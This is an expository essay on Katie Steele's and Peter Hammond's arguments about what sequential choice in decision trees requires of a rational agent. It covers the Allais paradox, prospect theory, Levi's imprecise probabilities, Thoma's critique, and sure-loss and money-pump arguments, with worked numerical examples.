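# Katie Steele and Peter Hammond on What Sequential Choice Requires of a Rational Agent

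## Expected utility theory, two ways to weaken it, and choice in stages

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with what she believes and values. According to its orthodox form, expected utility theory, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible result by its probability. This rule rests on a few conditions on preference, called axioms, and anyone who satisfies all of them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), the philosopher Katie Steele asks which axioms a rational agent must satisfy at the least, and she looks for the answer in problems where the agent chooses more than once. The economist Peter Hammond had already argued that anyone who cares only about consequences, and who chooses consistently in problems of every shape,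 must maximise expected utility. Steele rejects his argument. She concludes that the axioms stand if it is irrational to make a series of choices that guarantees a loss. If it is not irrational, she argues, there is still a better case than most critics had allowed for thinking that giving up the independence axiom is worse than giving up the ordering axiom.

### Lotteries, utilities and axioms

A lottery, in this literature, is any list of prizes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

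EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The agent's preferences among lotteries determine her utilities, which measure how much she values the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which Steele wrote with H. Orri Stefánsson, gives an example with three holidays. An agent likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. Only the relative distances between utilities matter, so putting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would move Bangkok to 4 and change none of her choices.

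John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit this formula if and only if they satisfy ordering, independence and a third axiom, continuity.

The ordering axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or judges them equally good. Transitivity means that if she likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, she likes Z at least as much as X. More philosophers doubt completeness than transitivity. It is far from obvious that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

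The independence axiom concerns any two lotteries L and M, each mixed with the same third lottery N in the same proportion, so that the agent gets L (or M) with probability p and N otherwise. It requires her to rank the two mixtures just as she ranks L and M. The rationale is that N is equally likely whichever mixture she takes, so it gives her no reason to favour either. Continuity requires that if M lies between L and N in her ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The theorem depends on continuity, but the dispute Steele enters is about the other two axioms.

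### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), presents these choices using a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
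| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

The agent chooses between lotteries A and B, and separately between C and D. A is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while B is $1 million for sure. C is a 10% chance of $5 million, and D is an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people choose B because they don't want to risk a certain million, but choose C over D because they will probably win nothing either way, and a prize five times as large seems to them worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

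Tickets 90 to 100 show the conflict. On those eleven tickets, A and C offer the same gamble, with ten chances in eleven of $5 million and one in eleven of nothing, while B and D offer a sure $1 million. So A is an 11% chance of the gamble mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, and B is an 11% chance of the sure million mixed with the same 89%. C and D differ from A and B only in that the 89% chance is of nothing. By independence, A and B must be ranked in the same order as the gamble and the sure million, and so must C and D. Anyone who prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C.

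If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring B to A requires u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), which reduces to 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m). Preferring C to D requires 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), so again no utilities are consistent with both preferences.

Some defenders of the theory answer that the table misdescribes the outcomes. They say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million brings regret, which makes it worse than just winning nothing. Once the descriptions differ, independence no longer links the two choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same move could explain away any violation of the theory. The move also doesn't apply to an agent who cares only about money and still prefers B and C. Thoma thinks we can conceive of such an agent, and that it is not immediately obvious she fails to serve her own ends.

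### Giving up independence

The familiar response was to relax independence. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, lists authors who had done this, beginning with Paul Samuelson in 1950. The version that Steele considers is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as an account of how people in fact choose. They also gave new evidence that people violate the axiom. They offered 156 money managers two choices of the Allais type, with prizes that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% took a sure $25,000 over a gamble that could pay $75,000. The second choice removed $25,000 from both options in the same range of outcomes, and 77% took the option with the $75,000 prize. Overall, 53% of the managers made the pair of choices that violates independence.

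In cumulative prospect theory, the agent multiplies the value of each prize by a decision weight instead of its probability. For gains, the weights come from a function w that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weight of a prize is w(the probability of getting that prize or better) minus w(the probability of getting something better). If w(p) = p, each weight equals the prize's probability and the rule is the same as expected utility.

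Suppose instead that w(p) = p², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. In lottery A the top prize has probability 0.10, so its weight is 0.10² = 0.01. The chance of at least $1 million is 0.99, so the weight of $1 million is 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701. The four values are:

- A: 0.01 × 2 + 0.9701 × 1 = 0.9901
- B: 1² × 1 = 1
- C: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02
- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

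This agent prefers B to A and C to D, as Allais's subjects did. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose A (1.09 against 1) and C (0.20 against 0.11). The two agents differ because squaring the probabilities makes a drop of one percentage point matter more near certainty. Going from 100% to 99% lowers the weight by 0.0199, while going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021.

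Squaring is a weighting chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and it doesn't fit human data. It shrinks every probability between 0 and 1, whereas Tversky and Kahneman describe people who overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. The full theory also gives losses their own weighting function and uses a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains.

If the agent squared each probability separately, a coin toss between $1 million and slightly more than $1 million would be worth about 0.25 + 0.25, or half as much as $1 million for certain, even though it can never pay less. Weighting cumulative probabilities instead rules out such results. Every lottery still receives a single number, so the agent's preferences remain complete and transitive. They therefore satisfy ordering, but they violate independence.

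### Giving up ordering

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, kept the expected utility formula but dropped the assumption that an agent has only one assignment of probabilities and utilities to put into it. Her evidence may not settle how probable an event is, and her values may not settle how good an outcome is, so Levi represents her by all the assignments she regards as permissible. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them, and a rational agent chooses only E-admissible options.

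Suppose an agent regards both 0.4 and 0.7 as permissible probabilities that a candidate will win an election. She can bet on the candidate, bet against the candidate, or take a flat payment. The payoffs below are in units of utility.

| Option | Candidate wins | Candidate loses | Expected utility at 0.4 | Expected utility at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the candidate | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Bet against her | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
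| Flat payment | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The bet against is best at 0.4 and the bet on is best at 0.7, so both are E-admissible. The flat payment is best at neither and drops out, even though it beats the first bet at 0.4 and the second at 0.7. (Allowing the probabilities in between would not save it, since at every one of them the better of the two bets is worth at least 5.)

The agent finds the two bets incomparable, meaning that she ranks neither above the other and does not judge them equally good. If she judged them exactly equal, any small bonus to one should make her prefer it. But adding 0.1 to both payoffs of the bet on the candidate raises its expected utilities to 4.1 and 7.1, and the bet against is still best at 0.4, so both bets remain E-admissible. Her preferences are therefore incomplete and violate the ordering axiom.

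This theory can also accommodate the Allais choices if the agent has more than one permissible utility for the same prize. Suppose winning nothing still has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, but the agent regards both 2 and 1.05 as permissible utilities for $5 million. If the utility is 2, A and C are the best options in their pairs. If it is 1.05, B and D are best, because A is then worth 0.995 and C 0.105. Each lottery is therefore E-admissible in its pair, so the agent may choose B from one pair and C from the other. Each utility assignment on its own satisfies independence.

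In her abstract, Steele describes Levi's theory as relaxing "at least ordering", a qualification she explains in an earlier paper, *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007). Levi lets the agent break ties among E-admissible options by security, for instance by taking the one whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the election case that favours the bet on the candidate, with a minimum of 4 against 3. An agent who applied the security test first would take the flat payment instead. Levi regarded these secondary considerations as innocuous. In the 2007 paper, Steele finds a two-step rule of this kind very plausible but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than a mere failure of ordering does.

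### Choosing in stages

Everything so far concerns a single choice. A decision tree represents a problem that unfolds over time, starting from its root. The agent chooses a branch at each square, chance determines the branch at each circle, and the final branches end in outcomes. The continuation tree at any point is the part of the tree still ahead of her. A plan specifies what she will do at every square she might reach.

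The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Homer's Ulysses, who faces a decision tree with two choice nodes. At the first, he either has his crew tie him to the mast and gets home to Ithaca with some humiliation, or sails past the Sirens unbound. If he sails unbound, he reaches the second node, where he can stay on the island or continue home with his dignity intact. At the outset he ranks the dignified return first, the humiliating return second and the island last. He also knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

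A myopic chooser ignores how she will choose later and treats every path through the tree as open to her. A myopic Ulysses sets out for the dignified return, hears the song and stays on the island, the outcome he had ranked last. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best option now in light of them. A sophisticated Ulysses works backwards from the second square, where he would choose to stay. He sees that sailing unbound would leave him on the island, so he chooses to be tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even against her later preferences. A resolute Ulysses sails unbound, hears the song and goes home anyway.

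He would do best of the three by his original ranking, though it is unclear whether anyone can choose that way. The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina defended resolute choice for agents whose tastes stay the same but whose preferences violate independence. Such agents may find, halfway through a tree, that their original plan no longer looks best. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that resolute choice makes sense even for them. They argue that choosing against one's preferences, all things considered, "would seem to defy the very notion of preference", and that if the agent values keeping to her plans, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes. They therefore take a rational agent to be sophisticated. But they allow that defenders of resolute choice may be reading the trees differently, so that a later square is not a point at which the agent is free to make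 a new choice.

Decision trees entered the argument over the axioms because intuitions about single choices were no longer advancing it. Independence seems compelling in the abstract, but preferring B and C seems sensible in the particular case. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, says the main objection to requiring independence is that it would rule out such preferences, which many think rational. A defender of the axiom can always reply that we should discard the intuition about the case instead. By 1988 the disagreement had three sides. The *Editors' Note* to an exchange in *Economics and Philosophy* lists Teddy Seidenfeld as willing to give up ordering, McClennen as willing to give up independence, and Hammond as opposed to weakening the theory at all.

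A decision problem in stages provides a test that does not assume either axiom at the outset. We can ask whether an agent's preferences lead her to abandon a plan she ranked best, or to end up worse off by her own standards than she needed to be. Decision trees are also particularly well suited to testing independence, because chance can settle the shared part of two lotteries before the agent chooses. In the Allais case, she might first learn whether the ticket is one of the eleven from 90 to 100 and, if it is, choose between the gamble and the sure million. By then, the draw has ruled out the other tickets, whose shared prize independence tells her to disregard.

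The test has not produced agreement. Thoma observes that showing an agent who violates independence to be irrational requires showing that she will behave in the damaging way and that it is irrational to do so. Seidenfeld accepts that she will behave this way but thinks it isn't irrational, since she had no better option. McClennen agrees that the behaviour would be irrational, but denies that she has to engage in it. Hammond thought he could start from something nearly everyone accepted. He opens his 1988 paper by calling it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts get their value from their consequences, a passage Levi quotes and then disputes in *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991).

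## Hammond's derivation of expected utility from behaviour in decision trees

Hammond came to decision trees through the theory of social choice, which studies how a group should choose. Kenneth Arrow had assumed that a society ranks its options in a complete and transitive order. He defended this by arguing that when a society decides in several stages, the route it takes should not affect where it ends up. Hammond recalls in *Rationality in Economics* that he thought of a variation in 1974, which was that the consequences of an agent's behaviour should depend only on which consequences are feasible, and not on the structure of the tree. His 1977 paper showed that an individual can extend her choices consistently to every tree if and only if they correspond to an ordering, according to the abstract in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a University of Warwick list of his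 papers. By 1988 he had added chance events to the trees and derived independence as well.

### The premises

Hammond does not start from preferences. He starts from a rule that specifies, for every square in every tree, which of the available moves are acceptable. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the conditions he had placed on this rule in 1988:

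- The rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose branches end in consequences from some fixed set (unrestricted domain). Every branch at a chance point must have a positive probability.
- At each square the rule names at least one acceptable move. It may name several.
- The acceptable moves at a square are the same as if the continuation tree were a fresh problem (subtree consistency).
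- If two trees offer the same set of attainable consequences, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both (consequentialism).

Consequences here include lotteries. For any tree T, let F(T) be the set of lotteries that the plans available in T would produce, and let Φ(T) be the set of lotteries the agent can end up with if she makes only acceptable moves. Consequentialism requires that Φ(T) = Φ(T′) whenever F(T) = F(T′).

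Hammond calls subtree consistency "almost tautological", because an agent who has reached a square faces only the continuation tree. Even a myopic Ulysses satisfies it, since he stays on the island whether we consider his second square alone or as part of the voyage. His behaviour conflicts with his plan, but the condition applies only to behaviour. A resolute Ulysses violates it, unless keeping a resolution counts as one of the consequences, which Hammond allows.

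Consequentialism is more demanding. If Ulysses could choose directly among his three outcomes, he would take the dignified return. Neither the myopic nor the sophisticated Ulysses gets it on the actual voyage, so both violate the condition. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond accepts that myopic choosers will usually violate it.

### Deriving the ordering axiom

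X counts as at least as good as Y if X is acceptable when X and Y are the only options. At least one option is always acceptable under the rule, so of any two options, one is at least as good as the other, which means the relation is complete.

Hammond derives transitivity using a two-stage decision tree. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each time finding only the winner acceptable. Offered all three at once, she must find at least one acceptable. Suppose X is acceptable. At the first square of the tree she either takes Y or moves on, and at the second she chooses between X and Z. All three options are still feasible, so by consequentialism X must again be among the lotteries she may end up with. But when the second square is taken on its own, only Z is acceptable, so by subtree consistency she never takes X in this tree, which is a contradiction. The same argument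 rules out Y if the second square offers X and Y, and Z if it offers Y and Z.

Ties can also break transitivity, so excluding cycles of this kind is not quite enough. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, outlines a fuller proof that uses the same sort of tree in two ways:

- If X is acceptable from a larger set, X is at least as good as any other member Y, because X must remain acceptable beside Y at the second square.
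- If X is acceptable from the larger set and Y is at least as good as X, then Y is acceptable from that set too. The agent may go to the second square, and once there she may take Y.

Suppose X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z. When all three are available, if Z is acceptable, so is Y, and if Y is acceptable, so is X. At least one of the three must be acceptable, so X must be. Therefore X is at least as good as Z.

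### Deriving the independence axiom

To derive independence, Hammond uses a tree in which chance moves first. With probability p, the agent reaches a decision node where she chooses between lotteries L and M. Otherwise she gets N. She has two possible plans, so the feasible set contains two mixtures, pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N.

By subtree consistency, she chooses at the square as she would in a fresh choice between L and M. The mixture containing L is therefore in the choice set exactly when L is at least as good as M. Now offer her the two mixtures in a single choice. The feasible set is the same, so by consequentialism the choice set is the same. Writing ≽ for "at least as good as", we get

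pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N if and only if L ≽ M,

which is the independence axiom.

The agent who squares cumulative probabilities has preferences that violate independence, and she cannot satisfy both consequentialism and subtree consistency. Let p be 0.11, let L be the gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million, and let M and N both be $1 million for sure. At the square, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth 1, so she takes the gamble. Over the whole tree, she has then chosen Allais's lottery A, worth 0.9901. In a single choice between A and B she would have taken B, worth 1, so she has violated consequentialism. She could satisfy it by taking the sure million at the square, but she would then violate subtree consistency, because she would take the gamble if she faced that choice as a fresh problem.

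Conversely, Hammond notes that any agent who maximises an ordering that satisfies independence will meet all the premises, so the premises restrict behaviour in no other way. The condition that chance probabilities be positive is necessary. According to Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996), the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries if trees could contain branches with zero probability.

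### Continuity and state independence

Ordering and independence are not enough to derive expected utility. Hammond's counterexample is an agent who compares lotteries over three prizes by their chance of the best prize, and considers the second prize only to break ties. She satisfies both axioms, but she prefers any chance of the best prize, however small, to the second prize for certain, even if she otherwise gets the worst prize. She therefore finds no mixture of the best and worst prizes exactly as good as the second, so no utilities fit her choices.

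Hammond excludes the agent with three prizes by adding a continuity premise. It applies to a series of trees that differ only in their chance probabilities, where those probabilities approach the positive probabilities of a final tree. If a move is acceptable throughout the series, it must be acceptable in the final tree. The agent violates this. She prefers a 50.1% chance of the best prize, and otherwise the worst, to an even chance of the best or the second. She still does at 50.01% and at 50.001%, but at exactly 50% her preference reverses. With continuity added, the premises hold if and only if the agent maximises expected utility.

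So far the probabilities have been given in the trees. Hammond also allows points where an uncertain event, such as a horse race, is resolved but has no given probability. Here his premises, including continuity, show only that the agent maximises a sum of values v(s, y), where v(s, y) is the value of consequence y in state s. If she pays a lot for a bet that wins when it rains, she may think rain is likely, or she may value money more when it rains.

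State independence removes the second explanation by requiring the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state. The 2022 paper shows that the values then take the form v(s, y) = aₛ + rₛu(y), where u is a single utility function. Dividing each rₛ by the sum of all the rₛ gives her probability for state s. This requires at least three consequences that she ranks differently. The result is subjective expected utility theory, in which the agent's choices determine both her utilities and her probabilities.

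### Completeness and what an observer can tell

The one-line derivation of completeness used only the condition that some move is always acceptable. Hammond defends the condition with Arrow's remark, "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." If the agent can abstain, abstaining is one of her options and belongs in the tree. This is a good reason to think that she will always do something, but a weaker reason to think that she has ranked her options.

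Grilo and Anthony DiGiovanni discussed this gap on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. Grilo's post, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), shares its title with Hammond's 1988 paper and summarises that paper's theorems in plain language. The AI model Claude wrote the summary, and Hammond approved it. DiGiovanni replied that the result shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as satisfying completeness, whereas he was asking whether we should have complete preferences when we compare options to make a decision. Grilo agreed and added Claude's explanation that when the rule allows either option, the theorem treats them as equally good, but an agent who found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave in the same way.

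That is correct for any single pair. Across several choices, though, the theorem does exclude some behaviour that comes naturally to an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent with two permissible probabilities for an election is an example. When she chooses between a bet on the candidate and a bet against, she finds both acceptable, whether or not the bet on the candidate carries a bonus of 0.1. But when she chooses between the bet on the candidate with the bonus and the same bet without it, only the one with the bonus is acceptable. If "both acceptable" means "equally good", these three judgements violate transitivity, so her behaviour does not fit any complete ordering.

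She must therefore violate one of the premises, in this case consequentialism. In a single choice among the three bets, she rejects the plain bet on the candidate. Suppose instead that she is first offered the improved bet and, if she declines it, chooses between the other two. She may decline it, since she may then bet against the candidate. But at the second choice the plain bet is acceptable again. What she may end up with therefore depends on the shape of the tree, which consequentialism rules out.

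Hammond gives a similar example in which a society of two people ranks one option above another only if both people prefer it. Both prefer *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*, and they disagree about every other pair. At a square that offers only *a* and *d*, the society ranks nothing above *d*. To avoid choosing *d*, it has to remember that it gave up *b* earlier in the tree. Hammond objects that it would also have to ask what it had passed over before the tree began, and that the tree might no longer describe the whole problem.

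DiGiovanni's point still holds as a limit on the theorem, which is about behaviour. An agent can leave options unranked while she deliberates and still satisfy every premise, as long as what she finds acceptable fits some complete ordering.

### Consequences and the shape of the tree

Consequentialism has drawn most of the criticism. Hammond replies to critics who think something besides consequences matters, such as rights or regret, by asking them to count it as a consequence. He concedes that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies what counts as a consequence, and he would rather argue about what should count.

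This reply is hard to reconcile with the unrestricted domain. Suppose that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different consequence from simply winning nothing. The independence proof then requires a single choice between mixtures that contain this consequence. But in Allais's choice between C and D, nobody offers the agent a sure million, so she cannot turn one down. Hammond wants the rule to cover hypothetical problems too, but he asks only for logically possible trees, and a tree in which someone declines an offer she never had is logically impossible. Including more about how the agent reached a consequence in its description therefore leaves fewer trees available for the proofs.

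Even with a fixed list, caring only about consequences does not obviously make the shape of the tree irrelevant. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), McClennen makes it a separate condition that choices in a tree should agree with choices in its one-shot version, where the agent picks a whole plan at the start. Hammond does not list this condition, but McClennen argues that it follows from the way Hammond interprets and applies his principle. Someone can therefore agree that acts get their value from their consequences and still ask for an argument that the two versions must match. McClennen's own resolute chooser makes them match but gives up subtree consistency.

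Levi denies that a concern for consequences implies the match. In his starting example, the agent has two options, each leading to a further choice between two outcomes. In the one-shot version she picks one of the four outcomes directly, but in the tree she first picks only a direction, and the outcome depends on what she does next. Suppose the left branch leads to outcomes 1 and 2, and she predicts that she would take 2. Going left would then not lead to outcome 1, although one of her plans does. Hammond's feasible set F(T) still includes outcome 1, because it contains the result of every plan, even those she would abandon. So a sophisticated chooser can care only about consequences and still end up with different ones in two trees that Hammond counts as equivalent. This seems the most damaging objection to the claim that Hammond's premise was "almost unquestioned".

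Steele also finds the argument inadequate. According to its abstract, her *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises four of Hammond's papers, from 1977 to 1988, and offers a related argument that "better achieves Hammond's aims". Her appeal to a guaranteed loss suggests what she thought was missing, although this is a reconstruction from the abstract. Hammond shows that an agent who violates independence will choose differently in differently shaped trees, but he does not show that this leaves the agent worse off by her own standards, which a guaranteed loss would show.

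### Two standards of success

Thoma asks what those standards are. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* she describes an agent, Frieda, who has the Allais preferences and faces the staged version of the choice between C and D. If Frieda reaches the square where she chooses between the gamble and the sure million, she prefers the million. Her choices over the whole tree therefore amount to D, although she preferred C at the start.

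Whether Frieda has failed to serve her own ends depends on the standard we use. One possible standard, which Thoma calls "open prospects", is that an agent should do well by her preferences among the lotteries still open to her. This standard supports sophisticated choice, and by it Frieda was right to take the million. It gives her no reason to care, at the later square, that she is no longer on course for the lottery she liked best at the start. The alternative, "initial prospects", judges her choices throughout by her preferences among the lotteries available at the outset. Frieda still has those preferences at the later square, so by this standard she should have taken the gamble. Initial prospects supports consequentialism, but it does not support sophisticated choice, because it requires her to choose against her preferences among her remaining options.

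Hammond's proof depends on both requirements, but neither standard justifies both of them. An agent who satisfies independence meets both requirements automatically, but that gives Frieda no reason to become such an agent. Thoma also considers the possibility that both sets of preferences count. Frieda's ends would then conflict and she would have to compromise, but nothing would require her to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

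A defender of Hammond could object that he never assumes sophisticated choice, since subtree consistency holds even for myopic agents. This helps little, because the proof still needs one part of sophisticated choice. Frieda's tree contains a single square, so she never has to predict later choices, but she must choose at that square by her preferences among the options still open. Initial prospects does not support this requirement. The defender would do better to reject initial prospects as a standard, since Thoma herself finds it intuitively implausible, but without it consequentialism loses its justification.

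### Hammond's replies

Hammond is modest about what the theorem achieves. In the 1996 paper he writes that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", by which he means maximising subjective expected utility and updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. He thinks they indicate only that critics should go beyond one-shot problems and explain how to choose in decision trees. He also denies that consistency is enough for rationality, since an agent could consistently minimise what she ought to maximise.

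The argument works as a challenge. Anyone who defends the Allais preferences has to say which premise she gives up and how she will then choose. But the critics can do both, since a resolute chooser gives up subtree consistency, a sophisticated one gives up consequentialism, and each can say what she will do in any given tree. Hammond needs a further argument to show that expected utility maximisers do better.

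His 2022 paper has a different starting point, which he told Grilo he regards as an advance on the 1988 paper. It uses an example from Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective expected utility theory. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Hammond calls buying the radio a predictably regrettable consequence. He means the result of a mistake that the agent could have recognised in advance, not bad luck or a feeling of regret.

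He then asks which preferences between pairs of options make it possible to avoid regrettable consequences at every point in every finite tree. He calls such preferences "prerational", and proves that they are exactly those that satisfy ordering, independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which extends independence to events without given probabilities. This makes the theorem easier to interpret, because Hammond can present avoiding regret as an ideal and show which preferences allow an agent to meet it. He no longer has to claim that anyone who cares about consequences will ignore the shape of the tree.

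The objections still apply, because the definition relies on the old premises. The set of regrettable options can never include every option on offer, so completeness again follows from the definitions, and an agent who picks arbitrarily between incomparable options still counts as indifferent. Hammond defines actual behaviour at a square by the continuation tree alone, which excludes resolute choice from the outset. He also measures regret against the outcomes of every available plan, and a sophisticated chooser disputes the inclusion of plans the agent would not have carried out.

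If the agent who squares probabilities takes the gamble at the later decision node, she ends up with A, which is regrettable compared with B when judged from the start of the tree. If she takes the sure million, that is regrettable compared with the gamble when judged from the later node. Hammond's definition counts both judgements, so her preferences cannot be prerational. The definition assumes that an agent must answer to both, and Thoma asked why she should have to.

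## Steele's replacement argument from sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, and lose 20 cents either way. In a diachronic Dutch book, the agent makes the bets at different times. In the abstract of *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Steele describes her replacement for Hammond's argument as a diachronic-Dutch-book-style argument. The agent in such an argument suffers a sure loss if she ends up worse off in every state than she would have under another plan available in the same decision tree, even if she ends up no poorer than she began.

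Thoma credits Steele with noticing that this is a stronger result than Hammond's. It compares two plans within one tree, outcome by outcome, whereas Hammond compares behaviour across trees. Someone who doesn't mind that the shape of a tree affects her choices may still mind having less money on every ticket than she could have had.

The premises below are a reconstruction from Steele's abstract and from what Thoma reports of her views:

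- At every square, a rational agent chooses by her preferences among the options still open, taking her own later choices into account.
- If she violates ordering or independence, there is some tree in which choosing this way leads her into a sure loss, or at least allows one.
- Preferences with this effect are irrational, even if the agent could not have relied on herself to carry out the better plan.

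### Independence and the price of commitment

The agent in the earlier example squares cumulative probabilities and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If her utility also rises in proportion to money up to $1 million, $995,000 has utility 0.995. Before the draw, she can pay $5,000 to bind herself to Allais's lottery B, the sure million. If she doesn't pay, she first learns whether the ticket is one of the eleven numbered 90 to 100. If it isn't, she gets $1 million. If it is, she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

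| Plan | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to be bound to B | $995,000 | $995,000 | $995,000 | 0.995 |
| Don't pay, later take the million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Don't pay, later gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing | 0.9901 |

She knows that she would gamble at the later square, because by then she would value the gamble above the million. If she doesn't pay, she will therefore get lottery A, worth 0.9901, so she pays. She would pay anything up to $9,900. She ends up with $995,000 on every ticket, when a free plan would have given her $1 million on each.

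This tree adapts one from Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. Her agent, Frieda, would take the sure million at the later square, so in the choice between C and D she pays to bind herself to C. Anyone with the Allais preferences is vulnerable in one of the two trees, depending on which option she prefers once she knows the ticket is among the eleven. If she is indifferent, Thoma adds a small bonus to one of the options.

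The method extends beyond Allais's lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers L to M, but prefers a mixture of M and N to the same mixture of L and N. A draw decides whether she gets N or a choice between L and M. Before the draw, someone offers to bind her to M for a fee. She expects to choose L if she gets the choice, so she will pay if the fee is small enough. This assumes that she would pay some tiny amount to get an option she prefers, an assumption Johan Gustafsson also makes in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An expected utility maximiser never pays such a fee, because she ranks L and M in the same order before and after the draw.

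R. A. Briggs describes a case in which the agent loses by turning down an offer. Buchak presents and answers it in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The agent, Rhoda, also squares cumulative probabilities, and she prefers B to A. Before she chooses, she can learn whether the ticket is one of the eleven and get a small bonus for doing so. Suppose the bonus adds 0.005 to the utility of every outcome. Rhoda knows she will gamble if she learns that the ticket is among the eleven, so accepting would give her A plus the bonus, worth 0.9951. She therefore turns down the information and takes B, worth 1. She could have accepted the information, received the bonus and still taken the million.

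### Ordering and Elga's two bets

For the ordering axiom, the case against cyclic preferences is simpler than the case for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A money pump is a series of offers that leads such an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. In the best-known version, she starts with X, swaps it for Z, swaps Z for Y, and finally pays to swap Y for X. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and stops at Z, but she still pays in Gustafsson's version. She starts with X, and the first offer lets her pay a small fee to keep it and end the offers. If she refuses, she can swap X for Y, and if she refuses that, she can swap X for Z. She would accept Z at the last offer, so she would accept Y at the second to avoid ending up with Z. At the first offer, her choice is therefore between Y and X less the fee. She prefers X to Y, so she pays if the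 fee is small enough, although she could have kept X by refusing every offer.

The best-known example comes from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010). An agent receives two offers in quick succession. The first bet loses $10 if some proposition H is true and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. She cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and will not change her opinion of H in between. If she accepts both, she gains $5 whether or not H is true.

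If H has probability p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars and the second 25p − 10. An agent with a single probability refuses the first only if p is at least 0.6, and the second only if p is at most 0.4, so she never refuses both. Suppose instead that an agent's permissible probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7. (Elga's example uses 0.1 to 0.8.) The first bet is worth $7.50 at 0.3 and −$2.50 at 0.7, and the second is worth −$2.50 at 0.3 and $7.50 at 0.7. Accepting and refusing are therefore both E-admissible for each bet. She may refuse both and get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

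Elga's main premise is that a rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. He has no further argument for it, and asks doubters to imagine someone refusing both. Levi was not persuaded by such cases. According to Elga, Levi accepted that his own theory can permit refusing both, and thought that forbidding it would impose an "excessive rigidity" on our judgments of probability over time.

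Levi's agent can also avoid the loss if she breaks ties by choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility. If she has accepted the first bet, she accepts the second, because that guarantees her $5, while refusing leaves her with a bet worth −$2.50 at one end of her range. If she has refused the first bet, she also refuses the second, because $0 is better than a bet that may be worth −$2.50. Looking ahead, she sees that accepting the first bet will lead to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so she accepts it.

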